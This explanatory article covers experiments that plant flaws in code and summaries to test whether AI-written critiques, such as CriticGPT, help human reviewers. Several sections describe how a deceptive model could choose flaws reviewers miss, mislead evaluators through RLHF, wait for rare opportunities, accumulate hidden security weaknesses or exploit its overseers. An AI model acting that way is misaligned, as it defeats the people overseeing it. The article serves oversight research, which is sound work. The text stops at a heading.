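# AI-Written Critiques as Aids for Finding Deliberately Planted Flaws

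## How experiments with planted flaws work

An experiment with planted flaws tests how well people find errors in a piece of work, and whether an AI model can help them find more. The experimenters deliberately put an error into a summary, a program or a scientific paper and record what it is. They then give the work to reviewers. Some reviewers work alone, while others also see critiques, which are written comments that each point out a specific problem. Researchers call the model that writes the critiques the critic, and the model or person that produced the work the generator.

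Most of the evidence comes from two OpenAI studies. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people short summaries, including some that humans had written to mislead, along with critiques written by a model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT, largely on programs with bugs inserted by paid contractors, and compared its critiques with those of human reviewers. Newer models are much more capable than the ones in both studies.

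### Why human judgement limits training

The interest in reviewers comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes three steps. People first rate or compare a model's outputs. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Finally, they train the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to define a good answer, since the raters only have to recognise one. But the procedure rewards whatever people approve of, so errors that raters regularly overlook go unpenalised, and errors that make an answer look better raise its score.

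Casper and colleagues cite a case from robotics in which researchers used ratings of two-dimensional images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, which looked the same on the screen.

Some bad ratings come from carelessness. Raters get tired, and those paid per item earn more by rushing. Casper and colleagues consider these lapses tractable, but they class two other problems as fundamental to RLHF: people judge hard tasks poorly even with full information and plenty of time, and a model can mislead them.

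Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much training can mislead reviewers, using a small code-writing model. Ten students with Python experience reviewed the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. A pilot study had found that these reviewers relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. After training, the reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely rose. The reviewers' error rate went from 31.3% to 45.7%. Two tests are a crude reward, and a developer with better checks would presumably see a smaller effect. Still, the reward correlated with the students' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as one student's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

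Better models may make the raters' job harder. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as a model becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler, and the comparisons RLHF depends on become harder to get right.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge reliably alone. These methods are now needed for much more than rating chatbot answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that human supervision scales badly when an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise. Even so, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed systems relied primarily on human evaluation. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was beginning to bring critics like CriticGPT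 into its own rating process, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Finding a flaw and checking one

Critiques are usually expected to help because checking a problem someone has named takes less work than finding it. One of the artificial tasks that Saunders and colleagues used illustrates this. The generator receives a logical formula made of many short clauses and must set each letter to true or false so that every clause is true. A reviewer without help goes through the clauses one by one. If a critique singles out the clause "not g, or f, or a", the reviewer only has to look up three values. If g is true and f and a are both false, the clause fails, and so does the whole answer.

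Saunders and colleagues also offer an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they need. Suppose a person can do only a modest amount of computation and a model can do any amount. A model that learns by imitating people can solve only problems that people could solve themselves (the class P). A model that learns from people's verdicts can also solve problems whose solutions people can check but might never find (the class NP). Critiques add another level, because the person has to recognise only whether an objection is valid, and training pushes the generator towards answers to which no valid objection exists. The analogy is not a proof about human reviewers, who get tired and can fall for a bad argument.

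The advantage also fails for some tasks. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan for dealing with climate change, which may be hard to judge because it raises complex economic questions whose answers may depend on climate predictions. A critique of such a plan could be as hard to assess as the plan itself.

Critiques can also be wrong, and a reviewer who cannot tell a false objection to good work from a true objection to bad work may end up worse off with a critic than without one. False objections make the benefit of critiques hard to measure. If reviewers who see critiques report more problems, they may have found more real flaws or believed more false claims. Experimenters plant a flaw so that they know of at least one real problem in the work.

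### One experiment, step by step

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a very small program. A user has asked for a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists, and the model has answered correctly:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

In Python, `[]` is an empty list. This function creates *n* separate empty lists and returns them together.

**Insert a flaw.** A contractor edits the code, a step that OpenAI calls tampering:

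```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The new version looks tidier and seems to do the same thing. It creates only one empty list, however, and returns *n* references to it. The fault appears when someone changes one of the lists:

```python
>>> lists = n_lists(3)
>>> lists
[[], [], []]
>>> lists[0].append(3)
>>> lists
[[3], [3], [3]]
```

The user added the number 3 to the first list and it turned up in all three. Programmers also make this mistake outside experiments. In *trouble with lists*, Wehren answered a puzzled beginner on a Python mailing list by quoting the Python reference manual's warning that the behaviour "often haunts new Python programmers". A revised wording, in Nexedi's hosted copy of Python's source, explains that Python refers to the same items several times instead of copying them.

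A hasty review would miss the bug. The function passes a test that it returns three lists and a test that all three are empty. When *n* is 1, there is nothing to share, so the program behaves correctly.

The contractor describes the planted bug in a comment like one a colleague might have left after spotting it. The grader then only has to judge whether a critique describes that bug. Without this record, someone would have to decide whether each complaint about the program is true and whether it matters, which can be as hard as the original review.

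One group of reviewers sees the request and the altered program. Another group sees the same material plus critiques from a model, which they may adopt, edit or ignore. The groups have different members because anyone who reviewed the same program twice would have an unfair advantage the second time. The experimenters can also grade the model's critiques on their own and compare that result with those of the two groups.

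Experimenters count the critiques that catch the planted bug. In the illustration, one critique catches it by highlighting `[[]] * n` and explaining, "This creates multiple references to the same list." Another complains that `n_lists` is not a very descriptive name. That may be fair, but it is a nitpick (true but unimportant), and it scores nothing because it does not mention the bug. A third critique might claim that the function crashes when *n* is zero. The function actually returns an empty list, so this would be a hallucinated problem, meaning a flaw that does not exist.

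The catch rate is the fraction of recorded flaws that a group names. Suppose 40 programs contain one planted bug each. If unaided reviewers name 12 of the bugs and reviewers with critiques name 20, the catch rates are 30% and 50%, so the critiques raised the catch rate by 20 percentage points.

A catch rate alone can overstate how useful a critic is. A critic that lists every conceivable complaint will eventually hit the recorded flaw, but it will also send reviewers after trivial or imaginary problems, so experimenters need to count nitpicks and hallucinated problems as well. The catch rate also leaves out real errors that nobody planted. And it is only a proxy for what developers want, which is a better generator at the end of training. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would train one code-writing model on ratings from assisted reviewers and another on ratings from unassisted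 ones, then compare the two. They found that too expensive, and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training.

### Where a flaw comes from

The line `[[]] * n` could have reached the reviewer by four routes.

A natural flaw is one that nobody intended, such as a mistake that a model or a beginner makes by accident. Most flaws that reviewers meet in practice are natural, but experimenters learn of one only after somebody has found it, so a collection of known natural flaws leaves out those that everyone missed.

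A person may plant the flaw, as in the experiment above. That person knows what the flaw is and can aim for a certain difficulty. But people's ideas of a good bug differ from the mistakes models make, a mismatch that McAleese and colleagues list among the main limitations of their study.

An experimenter can prompt or train a model to plant a flaw by writing subtly broken code. McAleese and colleagues propose this as a next step, since a model's deliberate bugs would plausibly resemble its usual output more than a contractor's bugs do. The experimenter still decides that there will be a flaw and can ask the model to record it.

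Alternatively, the flaw might come from a deceptive generator, which produces flawed work on purpose and picks flaws that it expects reviewers to miss. It might choose the shared list because the obvious tests pass. Nobody asked for the flaw, and the reviewers have no record of it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the need to supervise models that might try to mislead people, or hide information from them, as a reason to want critics that report every problem they can recognise.

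The categories of flaw sometimes overlap. The flaws in the programs that Wen and colleagues studied were natural in the sense that no one set out to mislead the students. But training had favoured programs that got past the students' kind of checking, and this can select for flaws that are hard to see.

The critique quoted above would be correct whichever route the line had taken, and just as easy to verify. What changes with the source is which flaws turn up, and how often. Write $p(f)$ for the share of a source's flaws that are of type $f$, and $c(f)$ for the chance that reviewers name a flaw of that type. The catch rate for that source is then an average:

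$$C = \sum_f p(f)\,c(f)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that contractors plant equal numbers of conspicuous and obscure bugs, and that unaided reviewers name 80% of the conspicuous ones and 20% of the obscure ones, for an overall catch rate of 50%. The same reviewers would catch only 20% of the bugs from a generator that inserts only obscure ones. Now suppose that critiques raise the catch rate for conspicuous bugs to 100% but don't help with obscure ones. The overall catch rate in the experiment rises from 50% to 60%, but reviewers still catch only 20% of the generator's bugs. If the critiques had helped only with obscure bugs, the experiment would have understated their value against this generator.

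There is some evidence that results on flaws from one source can fail to carry over to flaws from another. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On flaws that had emerged from ordinary RLHF, it did no better than chance. Such a detector is very different from a person reading a critique, so the result does not settle how critiques would fare, but it does mean that transfer from one source to another needs its own evidence. For the experiments with critiques, the question is how well the catch rate on flaws that people planted predicts the catch rate on flaws that a deceptive generator would choose.

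## Two views of what planted flaws can show

Supporters of planted flaws regard them as the best available test of whether a critic helps people, because the experimenters know what the flaws are. Sceptics reply that a deceptive generator would choose flaws that no planter thought of, so a good catch rate in an experiment may offer little reassurance about the case that worries them most. The two groups overlap, since several of the sceptics' arguments come from people who ran the experiments.

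### The case for planting flaws

Jan Leike, a co-author of both OpenAI studies, gives the fullest defence in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). He starts from a difficulty in measuring progress. A good test task should come from the real world and be too hard for people to judge without help, but it should also have a known answer so that experimenters can tell whether the help worked. These requirements conflict because when a real task is that hard to judge, usually nobody knows the answer.

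Researchers have two common ways around this, and Leike expects both to stop working eventually. One is to observe what happens, for example by running a piece of code. But Leike (2024) points out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody wants to learn whether an AI agent's actions would harm someone by letting the agent carry them out. The other is sandwiching, in which ordinary reviewers judge the work with a model's help and experts then check their verdicts. This requires experts whose judgement everyone trusts, but Leike told Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that experts are sometimes wrong, and that in his own field, AI alignment, they disagree about a great deal. He also described a preliminary experiment in which people who could not program used an assistant to look for problems in code, but did not know enough to ask it the right questions.

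Planting a flaw lets experimenters test reviewers without knowing whether the original work is correct. For example, nobody may know whether a model's long economic analysis is sound, but someone who swaps two columns in one of its tables knows the new version is worse. The experimenters then show each reviewer one version, picked at random, and ask whether it has a flaw and where. Leike told Filan that this works "even if you don't have any ground truth", and that experimenters can make the task as hard as they like. In his 2023 talk, he said that if the audience remembered only one idea, it should be this one.

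Showing some reviewers the original also helps distinguish a critic that finds flaws from one that merely makes people suspicious. Suppose that critiques raise the share of altered analyses that reviewers reject from 50% to 80%. If reviewers still reject 20% of the originals, as they did without critiques, they have become better at telling good work from bad. If they now reject 50% of the originals, they have become more willing to reject any analysis. The comparison works even if the original has natural flaws, because the altered version shares them and differs only in the planted flaw. Asking reviewers to name the flaw makes the test stricter, since they can reject a flawed analysis for the wrong reason.

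McAleese and colleagues had a more practical motive for planting bugs. They wanted to train a critic on people's rankings of its critiques, and they list four problems with collecting those rankings for critiques of unaltered answers.

Style influences which critique people prefer, so a fluent critic can win comparisons without finding more bugs.

Contractors may also be unable to tell whether an obscure claim is true. In one sample from the study, a short Python program encrypts a message. CriticGPT comments that the program loads its encryption library under a name that risks a clash with an older, insecure library, and that it throws away a tag that would reveal whether someone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues mention that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on this program is a hallucinated problem, but they do not say which. Someone who has never used the library is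 unlikely to be able to work it out.

Contractors may also overlook an important bug that the critiques missed, which makes the critiques look better than they are. Many answers contain no severe bug, so comments on those answers teach a critic little about finding one.

A recorded bug deals with most of this. According to OpenAI, the person who inserted a bug also compared the critiques of that program, and so could easily tell when one had caught it. Style also has little effect on judging whether a critique mentions a particular bug, and raters agreed about this more often than about a critique's other qualities. Every altered program contains at least one bug worth finding, so a critique that omits it has plainly missed something. The contractors altered model-written code, so most of each program still resembled the code the critic would be used on, which would not have been true of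 a ready-made collection of bugs from other sources.

The record helps less with obscure claims. A critique may catch the planted bug but also make three other complaints, and someone still has to decide whether those are true.

Planting also gives experimenters some control over difficulty, which they don't have with natural flaws. Leike suggests having some people plant flaws and others look for them, then discarding every flaw the second group finds. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors to insert bugs that an existing critic at least sometimes missed. A planter who aims for a subtle flaw is trying to hide it, as a deceptive generator would, whereas a model that makes an honest mistake is not. For a defender of the method, this makes planted flaws a better stand-in for deception than natural flaws, even though they look less like a model's everyday errors.

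### What a deceptive generator could do differently

McAleese and colleagues admit that inserted bugs differ from natural errors. On average, their inserted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than bugs that raters had already spotted in ChatGPT's answers. In the 2022 study of summaries, the planted flaws may instead have been easier to find than natural ones. A listener at Leike's 2023 talk asked whether the results implied that the planted flaws were less subtle than the flaws in the model's own summaries. Leike replied that people do introduce flaws that are not difficult to find. So people who try to plant subtle flaws can end up with ones that are either harder or easier to find than natural flaws.

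The problem goes beyond difficulty, because a deceptive generator would have options that a contractor paid to plant bugs lacks. The contractor has to put a bug into the program at hand and can stop when one seems good enough. A generator that writes thousands of programs could consider many possible bugs in each and insert one only if it seemed likely to go unnoticed. *Ansh Radhakrishnan's Shortform* describes an experiment in which a model rewarded for convincing but incorrect solutions learned to write increasingly subtle flaws, which fooled human judges.

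Human planters are also limited by what they know. McAleese and colleagues found from their contractors' reviews that some reviewers lacked necessary knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. The planters came from the same pool. A bug that depends on an obscure library feature could enter the test only if a planter knew that feature, while a language model may have seen the documentation of thousands of libraries in training.

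Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent a similar imbalance between generator and critic by training one model to do both jobs. They expected that the critic would then have access to any mistake the generator "knows about". This is a reasonable precaution, but flaws planted by people are a poor test of it, because people are unlikely to plant the flaws that matter here, which are those a model can recognise but a person would never have thought of.

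Most planted flaws also sit in one place. CriticGPT's critiques quote a passage and attach a comment to it, which suits a bug introduced by editing a line or two. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that complex bugs can extend over many lines and may be hard to locate or explain, and that they did not investigate such cases. For example, one function might report a waiting time in seconds while another, several hundred lines away, treats the number as milliseconds. Each function matches its own description, so a critic that examines one passage at a time could approve both. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* raises the same concern about draft legislation, where an overseer has to consider how different parts of a proposal interact as well as what each clause means. In his 2024 talk, Leike mentioned that a model could also spread out the damage by slipping in small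 security weaknesses one after another until it had enough of them to exploit.

A deceptive generator might also act very rarely. Leike described a model that behaves well on nearly all tasks while it waits for an opportunity. The catch rate might not change, but a much larger share of the reviewers' rejections would be mistaken. If reviewers with a critic reject 80% of flawed programs and 10% of sound ones, an experiment with 100 of each produces 90 rejections, 80 of them correct. If only one program in a thousand is flawed, the same reviewers would mistakenly reject about a hundred sound programs in that thousand and have an 80% chance of rejecting the flawed one. After that many false alarms, they may well stop paying attention to the critic, so the 80% catch rate would be unlikely to last.

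Planted flaws also stay fixed, while a generator in training would change. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has observed that much recent work on scalable oversight doesn't train the overseen model, although all of the theory depends on behaviour that emerges only through training. If reviewers start catching one kind of bug, the generator gets less reward for programs that contain it. Training could then lead it to write sound programs, as supporters of critiques hope, or programs with a kind of bug that reviewers still miss. A fixed set of planted bugs can't show which would happen.

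*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that oversight schemes will fail if the main system exploits the models that help supervise it, and predicts that these helpers will have exploitable weaknesses. A table in the article, labelled as subjective, rates the main system's ability to exploit a helper under scalable oversight as medium, its incentive to do so as high, and the overall risk as high. It rates the overall risk for auditing tools as low to medium. Under scalable oversight, the helper's verdict affects the main system's reward, so the system is rewarded for fooling the helper.

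All of these objections assume that the deceiver is competent. *When AI critique works even with misaligned models* examines what happens when it is not. Suppose people cannot spot a backdoor (a hidden way into a program) by reading difficult code, but can check an explanation of one. Developers therefore train a generator and a critic on simple tasks for which people have written both sound answers and backdoors. The post argues that critiques can still catch failures on the difficult tasks even if both models are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend), as long as the models control their behaviour imperfectly and sometimes slip up. If they never slip up, the method fails, and a high catch rate on human-made backdoors would not show which is the case.

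### Letting models plant the flaws

Leike's own remedy is to have models plant the flaws. He told Filan that this would give "a more honest distribution" of what AI systems would really do. The bugs would also no longer be limited by what a human planter knows, so they could depend on obscure libraries or distant parts of a large program. Experimenters could also produce far more of them than contractors could write by hand.

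In the simplest version, a model plants a flaw and explains it, someone checks the explanation, and reviewers who have not seen the explanation then look for the flaw. In 2024, Leike proposed training models to subvert oversight, or to introduce flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. Experimenters could reward the model whenever it plants a serious flaw that reviewers miss. After enough rounds, the model would have been through some of the selection that makes a deceptive generator dangerous, but the experimenters would still have a record of every flaw.

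The record of planted flaws is reliable only if people can check it. Filan worried that people and models might settle on things that look like problems to people, whether or not they are. A planter could then earn its reward by making a harmless change and giving an alarming explanation, and reviewers would be right to pass over the change. Leike answered that a person can read the planter's explanation and verify it. When Filan pressed him, he withdrew the term "ground truth" for the result but maintained that experimenters could become very confident in it. Filan himself saw a reason for hope, because a model that can persuade people that bad work is good may be less able to persuade them that it has made good work worse when it has not.

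Alterations can also leave traces, and a listener at the 2023 talk pointed out that reviewers or their assistants might notice that a text had been changed without noticing that the change was harmful. Leike agreed that such clues could be quite hard to remove. He thought models might make the problem worse, since an AI assistant could have a good sense of what a flaw looks like when an AI has been asked to insert it. The critic would then score well through a skill that is useless for finding flaws nobody requested. McAleese and colleagues checked their human-made bugs for such clues by training models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models struggled, which suggests there was no trivial clue. Experimenters could also make harmless edits to the comparison programs, so that signs of editing would no longer distinguish the flawed ones.

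A harder problem is that an experimenter who asks a model for its most subtle bug does not know whether the model could have produced a subtler one with more effort. This is worse if the model is deceptive, because planting easy bugs would make the reviewers look more reliable than they are. In his 2024 talk, Leike treated this as part of the wider question of elicitation, which means getting a model to use its full ability on a task. He invited his audience to disagree with his "bold claim" that solving elicitation would go a long way towards solving deception.

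He gave three arguments for it. First, if detecting bad behaviour is easier than producing it, a monitor that uses its full ability should catch a generator of similar size. Second, a generator that uses its full ability on the assigned task has none left for plotting. Third, developers who are good at elicitation could deliberately bring out a model's deceptive abilities, by training it to lie or insert security weaknesses, and then test whether their defences work.

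The third argument bears most directly on planted flaws, and it makes sense as a way to find weaknesses. If a model trained to plant flaws gets past the reviewers, the developers learn that their defences are inadequate. If it fails, they learn less, because a stronger attack might exist. The argument about spare capacity is the weakest. Leike acknowledged that a model could wait for a rare opportunity, but argued that it would still have to spend some capacity on every task checking whether the opportunity had come. How much capacity that takes is unknown, and it might be very little.

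Shah uses the term "alignment stress test" for starting with an adversarial model and checking whether oversight fixes it. He regards this as different from the goal of scalable oversight, which is to train a model under supervision from the beginning. A model that plants flaws on request belongs with the stress tests. It can show how reviewers cope with a strong attack, but not whether a generator trained with their help would become an attacker.

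### The assumption that every planter shares

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models reviewed code, when they wanted to know how many errors remained in a program after testing. In a method called error seeding, usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM, someone plants a known number of errors in the program, and testers then search for errors of any kind. The proportion of planted errors they find is used to estimate the proportion of natural errors they find. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

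The estimate is

$$\text{total natural flaws} = \text{natural flaws found} \times \frac{\text{planted flaws}}{\text{planted flaws found}}$$

Suppose experimenters plant 20 flaws in a program, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 natural flaws. The reviewers have caught 75% of the planted flaws. If they also caught 75% of the natural ones, the program started with 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 natural flaws, and 10 remain.

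The estimate depends on that "if". Suppose natural flaws are harder to see and the reviewers catch only 25% of them. Then the 30 they found came from a total of 120, and 90 remain. In both cases, the reviewers' list would contain 15 planted flaws and 30 natural ones.

Some algebra shows how the error behaves. Let $N$ be the true number of natural flaws, $c_N$ the rate at which reviewers catch natural flaws and $c_P$ the rate at which they catch planted ones. Reviewers find about $c_N N$ natural flaws, and the formula divides this number by $c_P$, so that

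$$\text{estimate} \approx N \times \frac{c_N}{c_P}$$

With rates of 25% and 75%, the estimate is a third of the true figure. Planting more flaws of the same kind would reduce the effect of luck but would not correct this error. If reviewers found 15 of 20 planted flaws, the true catch rate for planted flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between 32 and 54. Planting 2,000 would narrow that range, but the estimate would still be about a third of the true figure.

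Training critics on planted flaws can distort this estimate. Suppose a critic trained this way helps reviewers find 19 of the 20 planted flaws but no additional natural ones. The estimated total falls from 40 to about 32 and the estimated number remaining falls from 10 to fewer than 2, so the program looks much cleaner even though nobody has found anything new in it. Leike gave a similar warning about CriticGPT in his 2024 talk, noting that its headline improvement came from a test on the same kind of inserted bugs it had trained on, where one would expect it to do well.

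The experiments with critiques require a weaker assumption than Mills's formula does. They compare reviewers who have critiques with reviewers who do not, so only the improvement has to carry over to the flaws that matter, not the catch rate itself. If critiques raised the catch rate from 50% to 75% for planted flaws and from 10% to 20% for the flaws that matter, the experiment would badly overstate how much reviewers catch but correctly show that critiques help. A developer could rely on that result to decide whether to give reviewers a critic, but not to decide whether the reviewed work is safe to use.

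Even the weaker assumption needs support. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* proposes a standard for sandwiching experiments that applies equally well to planted flaws. Under this standard, anyone who expects a result to generalise should explain how the technique makes up for the overseer's weaknesses and argue that it will work similarly where people intend to use it. Critiques might help because people skim long programs and the critic comments on parts they skipped. One would then expect some benefit for any flaw in those parts, whoever put it there. Critiques might instead help because contractors favour certain tricks that the critic has learned to recognise, in which case the benefit would not extend to flaws from other sources. Leike seems to have had this danger in mind when he warned that the distribution of planted flaws "matters a lot, and it's quite difficult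 to make it natural". Having a model plant the flaws changes the distribution, probably for the better, but somebody still has to show that the new distribution resembles the one reviewers will face.

### Four questions in dispute

An experiment with planted flaws can test whether critiques help people at all. For critiques to count as helpful, reviewers would have to find more of the planted flaws without also accepting many more false complaints. If critiques do not help even in an experiment designed around known flaws, there is little point in asking about harder cases.

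If critiques do help people find planted flaws, the next question is whether they also help with natural ones. Ordinary mistakes are the easiest test because they are common and nobody has tried to hide them. They also matter in their own right, since a critic at work would mostly catch honest errors. Success on ordinary mistakes would not settle the argument about deception, but failure would be a bad sign for extending the results further.

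The sceptics' main claim is that the benefit may not last, because a generator could learn which flaws get past a reviewer with a critic and then produce those. Supporters can answer that each valid critique leaves fewer flaws that a generator could get past the reviewer. Which effect is larger depends on how many kinds of flaw both the critic and the reviewer still miss, and on how easily a generator can find them.

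Leike sees a critic that always reports the flaws it recognises as a possible answer to the worry about knowledgeable generators. If a model planted a hidden weakness in some code, a second copy of the same model should be able to recognise it, and such a critic would tell the reviewer. He would find it "very worrying" if critics recognised many more flaws than they reported, because people would be relying on an assistant that left out problems it could have pointed to.

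## Critiques of deliberately misleading summaries

In the earlier of OpenAI's two studies, Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on summaries, which almost anyone can check against the original text. Each summary covered one topic within a passage and was written in reply to a question such as "What happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990?" The passages were short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, mostly news. Contractors chose topics that required more than a keyword search. They usually added one topic that the passage did not mention, for which the correct summary was blank.

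### A critic that imitates people

The researchers trained their critic by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a language model to produce text similar to examples written by people. In the first round, contractors wrote summaries, and a model learned to write its own. Contractors then criticised the model's summaries, and a new version learned to write both summaries and critiques. In the last round, contractors judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict those judgements too. For this kind of summary, the training set held about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of helpfulness.

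Each critique had to describe one specific problem, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. Contractors rated severity on a four-level scale from minor to critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. They also sorted many of the critiques by type. Coverage critiques are about information missing from the summary, accuracy critiques are about errors, and coherence critiques are about confusing or poor writing.

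The judgements of helpfulness gave the researchers a way to rank critiques. They asked the model whether a critique was helpful and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two possible replies:

$$\text{helpfulness score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

A score near 1 means that the model expects a person to find the critique valid and useful.

Human raters found this critic's critiques helpful more often than those of a model trained like InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of the time, but substantially less often than critiques written by people. Saunders and colleagues thought the critic was unlikely to produce a critique that no contractor would have written, because it had learned only by imitation. It could still help a reviewer who had overlooked something that another person would have noticed.

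### How contractors wrote the misleading summaries

The contractors who planted flaws had to write summaries that were clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to recognise as such. They could contradict a hard-to-find part of the passage or something it only implied, or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The researchers asked for severe flaws of different kinds. Each contractor then wrote the "intended critique", usually only one per summary, which was the comment that a reviewer who spotted the flaw should make.

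One planter started with an honest summary which said that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by "the police service and ministry staff". The planter's only change was to replace "police service" with "judges". A reviewer working without help complained only that the summary omitted some duties of the ministry and of the country's Prosecutor's Office. A reviewer who saw the model's critiques adopted one objecting that the ministry was not responsible for offences by judges.

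Other planted flaws were much cruder. In two of the ten examples the paper prints from the experiment, the misleading summary is just "No answer", although the passage covers the topic. In a third, the summary says a man is hiding in the woods to urinate, when in the story he has had an accident and died. Unaided reviewers caught all three. The ten examples are not a fair sample, since the researchers drew them only from cases where every assisted reviewer had used at least one of the model's critiques. But they show that people told to hide a severe flaw sometimes planted an obvious one. The Azerbaijan flaw was well hidden, but the person who planted it rated it as minor.

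### The experiment

For each topic, the model wrote one summary and a contractor wrote two, one honest and one misleading. Six reviewers who had not read the passage before each reviewed one summary, so that each summary had one reviewer who saw critiques and one who did not.

The passages were between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. The researchers chose longer passages than those in the critic's training data because they wanted a larger effect, and they noticed no drop in critique quality.

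Assisted reviewers saw up to eight critiques of the summary. The researchers generated these at different temperatures, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, and then removed duplicates. The critiques appeared in order of helpfulness score, with the score beside each one. A reviewer could click on a critique to adopt it and then edit the wording. The model had to write critiques even when the summary was perfect, so reviewers of good summaries also saw objections.

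Reviewers had no time limit. They were supposed to spend long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They also rated each summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

The people who planted the flaws then read the critiques of their own misleading summaries. They checked whether each reviewer had named the intended flaw and judged whether the other critiques were valid.

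### What the reviewers found

The table gives the results for the misleading summaries. The ± figures are one standard error, a measure of how much a result would typically vary by chance.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

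The catch rate rose by 18 percentage points, from 27% to 45%. This is a relative gain of two thirds, although the paper says in its list of contributions that assisted reviewers found the intended critiques 50% more often. OpenAI used the 50% figure in its announcement for a different result, the increase in flaws found in model-written summaries.

The difference between 50% and 67% matters less than the uncertainty in both. If the two groups' errors are independent, the standard error of the gain is

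$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the true gain could plausibly lie anywhere between 4 and 32 points. Standard errors of 5 points are what one would expect from about 80 to 100 misleading summaries in each condition. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that critiques helped, but only a rough idea of how much.

The improvement looks smaller when measured by missed flaws. Unaided reviewers failed to name 73% of the planted flaws and assisted reviewers failed to name 55%, so the critiques eliminated about a quarter of the misses. Assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the flaws even though they had as much time as they wanted and were supposed to be thorough. The critic may have failed to detect some of these flaws and detected others without being able to describe them. A separate part of the study suggested that the models could recognise some bad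 summaries without explaining what was wrong with them.

If one unaided reviewer misses 73% of the flaws and a second independently misses the same share, both miss about 53% (0.73 × 0.73), so together they catch about 47%. In practice, two people would tend to miss the same well-hidden flaws, so they would catch fewer than that. The critic helped about as much as one could hope a second contractor would. That is valuable if critiques are cheap, but it is far from reliable oversight.

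Model critiques helped reviewers catch more flaws without taking more time. In an earlier trial, unaided reviewers spent 6.27 minutes on each summary and wrote 0.74 critiques, while those who saw eight model critiques spent 6.26 minutes and wrote 1.31. Reviewers who saw four model critiques spent 5.82 minutes and wrote 1.06. The longer list therefore helped reviewers report more, but it may have offset a small time saving.

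### Were the extra critiques true?

The people who planted the flaws judged almost the same share of complaints valid in both groups, 71% with help from the critiques and 73% without. This suggests that the critiques did not simply make people complain more, which should have raised the share of false complaints.

Reviewers wrote more critiques with help, but the share judged valid did not change, so the number of invalid critiques also rose. Dividing the valid critiques by the share judged valid gives about 0.85 critiques per summary without help and 1.35 with it. Invalid critiques therefore rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, or about one extra invalid critique for every two extra valid ones. Whether the extra valid critiques justify the extra invalid ones depends on how the critiques are used. Someone who checks every critique before acting on it would probably accept the increase.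 A developer who trains a model directly on the critiques would also penalise it for some things it did correctly.

The last row of the table shows valid and novel critiques, presumably those that named something other than the planted flaw. These rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, an increase so small that it could easily be chance. For these misleading summaries, the evidence that AI-written critiques helped people find planted flaws is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they helped with anything else.

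The model's own summaries had no recorded flaw to check against. Unaided reviewers criticised 54% of them and gave an average rating of 5.6, while assisted reviewers criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Saunders and colleagues take this to mean that the additional critiques changed reviewers' overall sense of quality, which seems right. But the lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate, because assisted reviewers saw objections to every summary, including the good ones. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor errors, and coverage critiques rose the most. A reviewer can nearly always say that a summary of a long text should have mentioned something else. However, assisted reviewers also found more major and critical errors.

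### How reviewers used the critic

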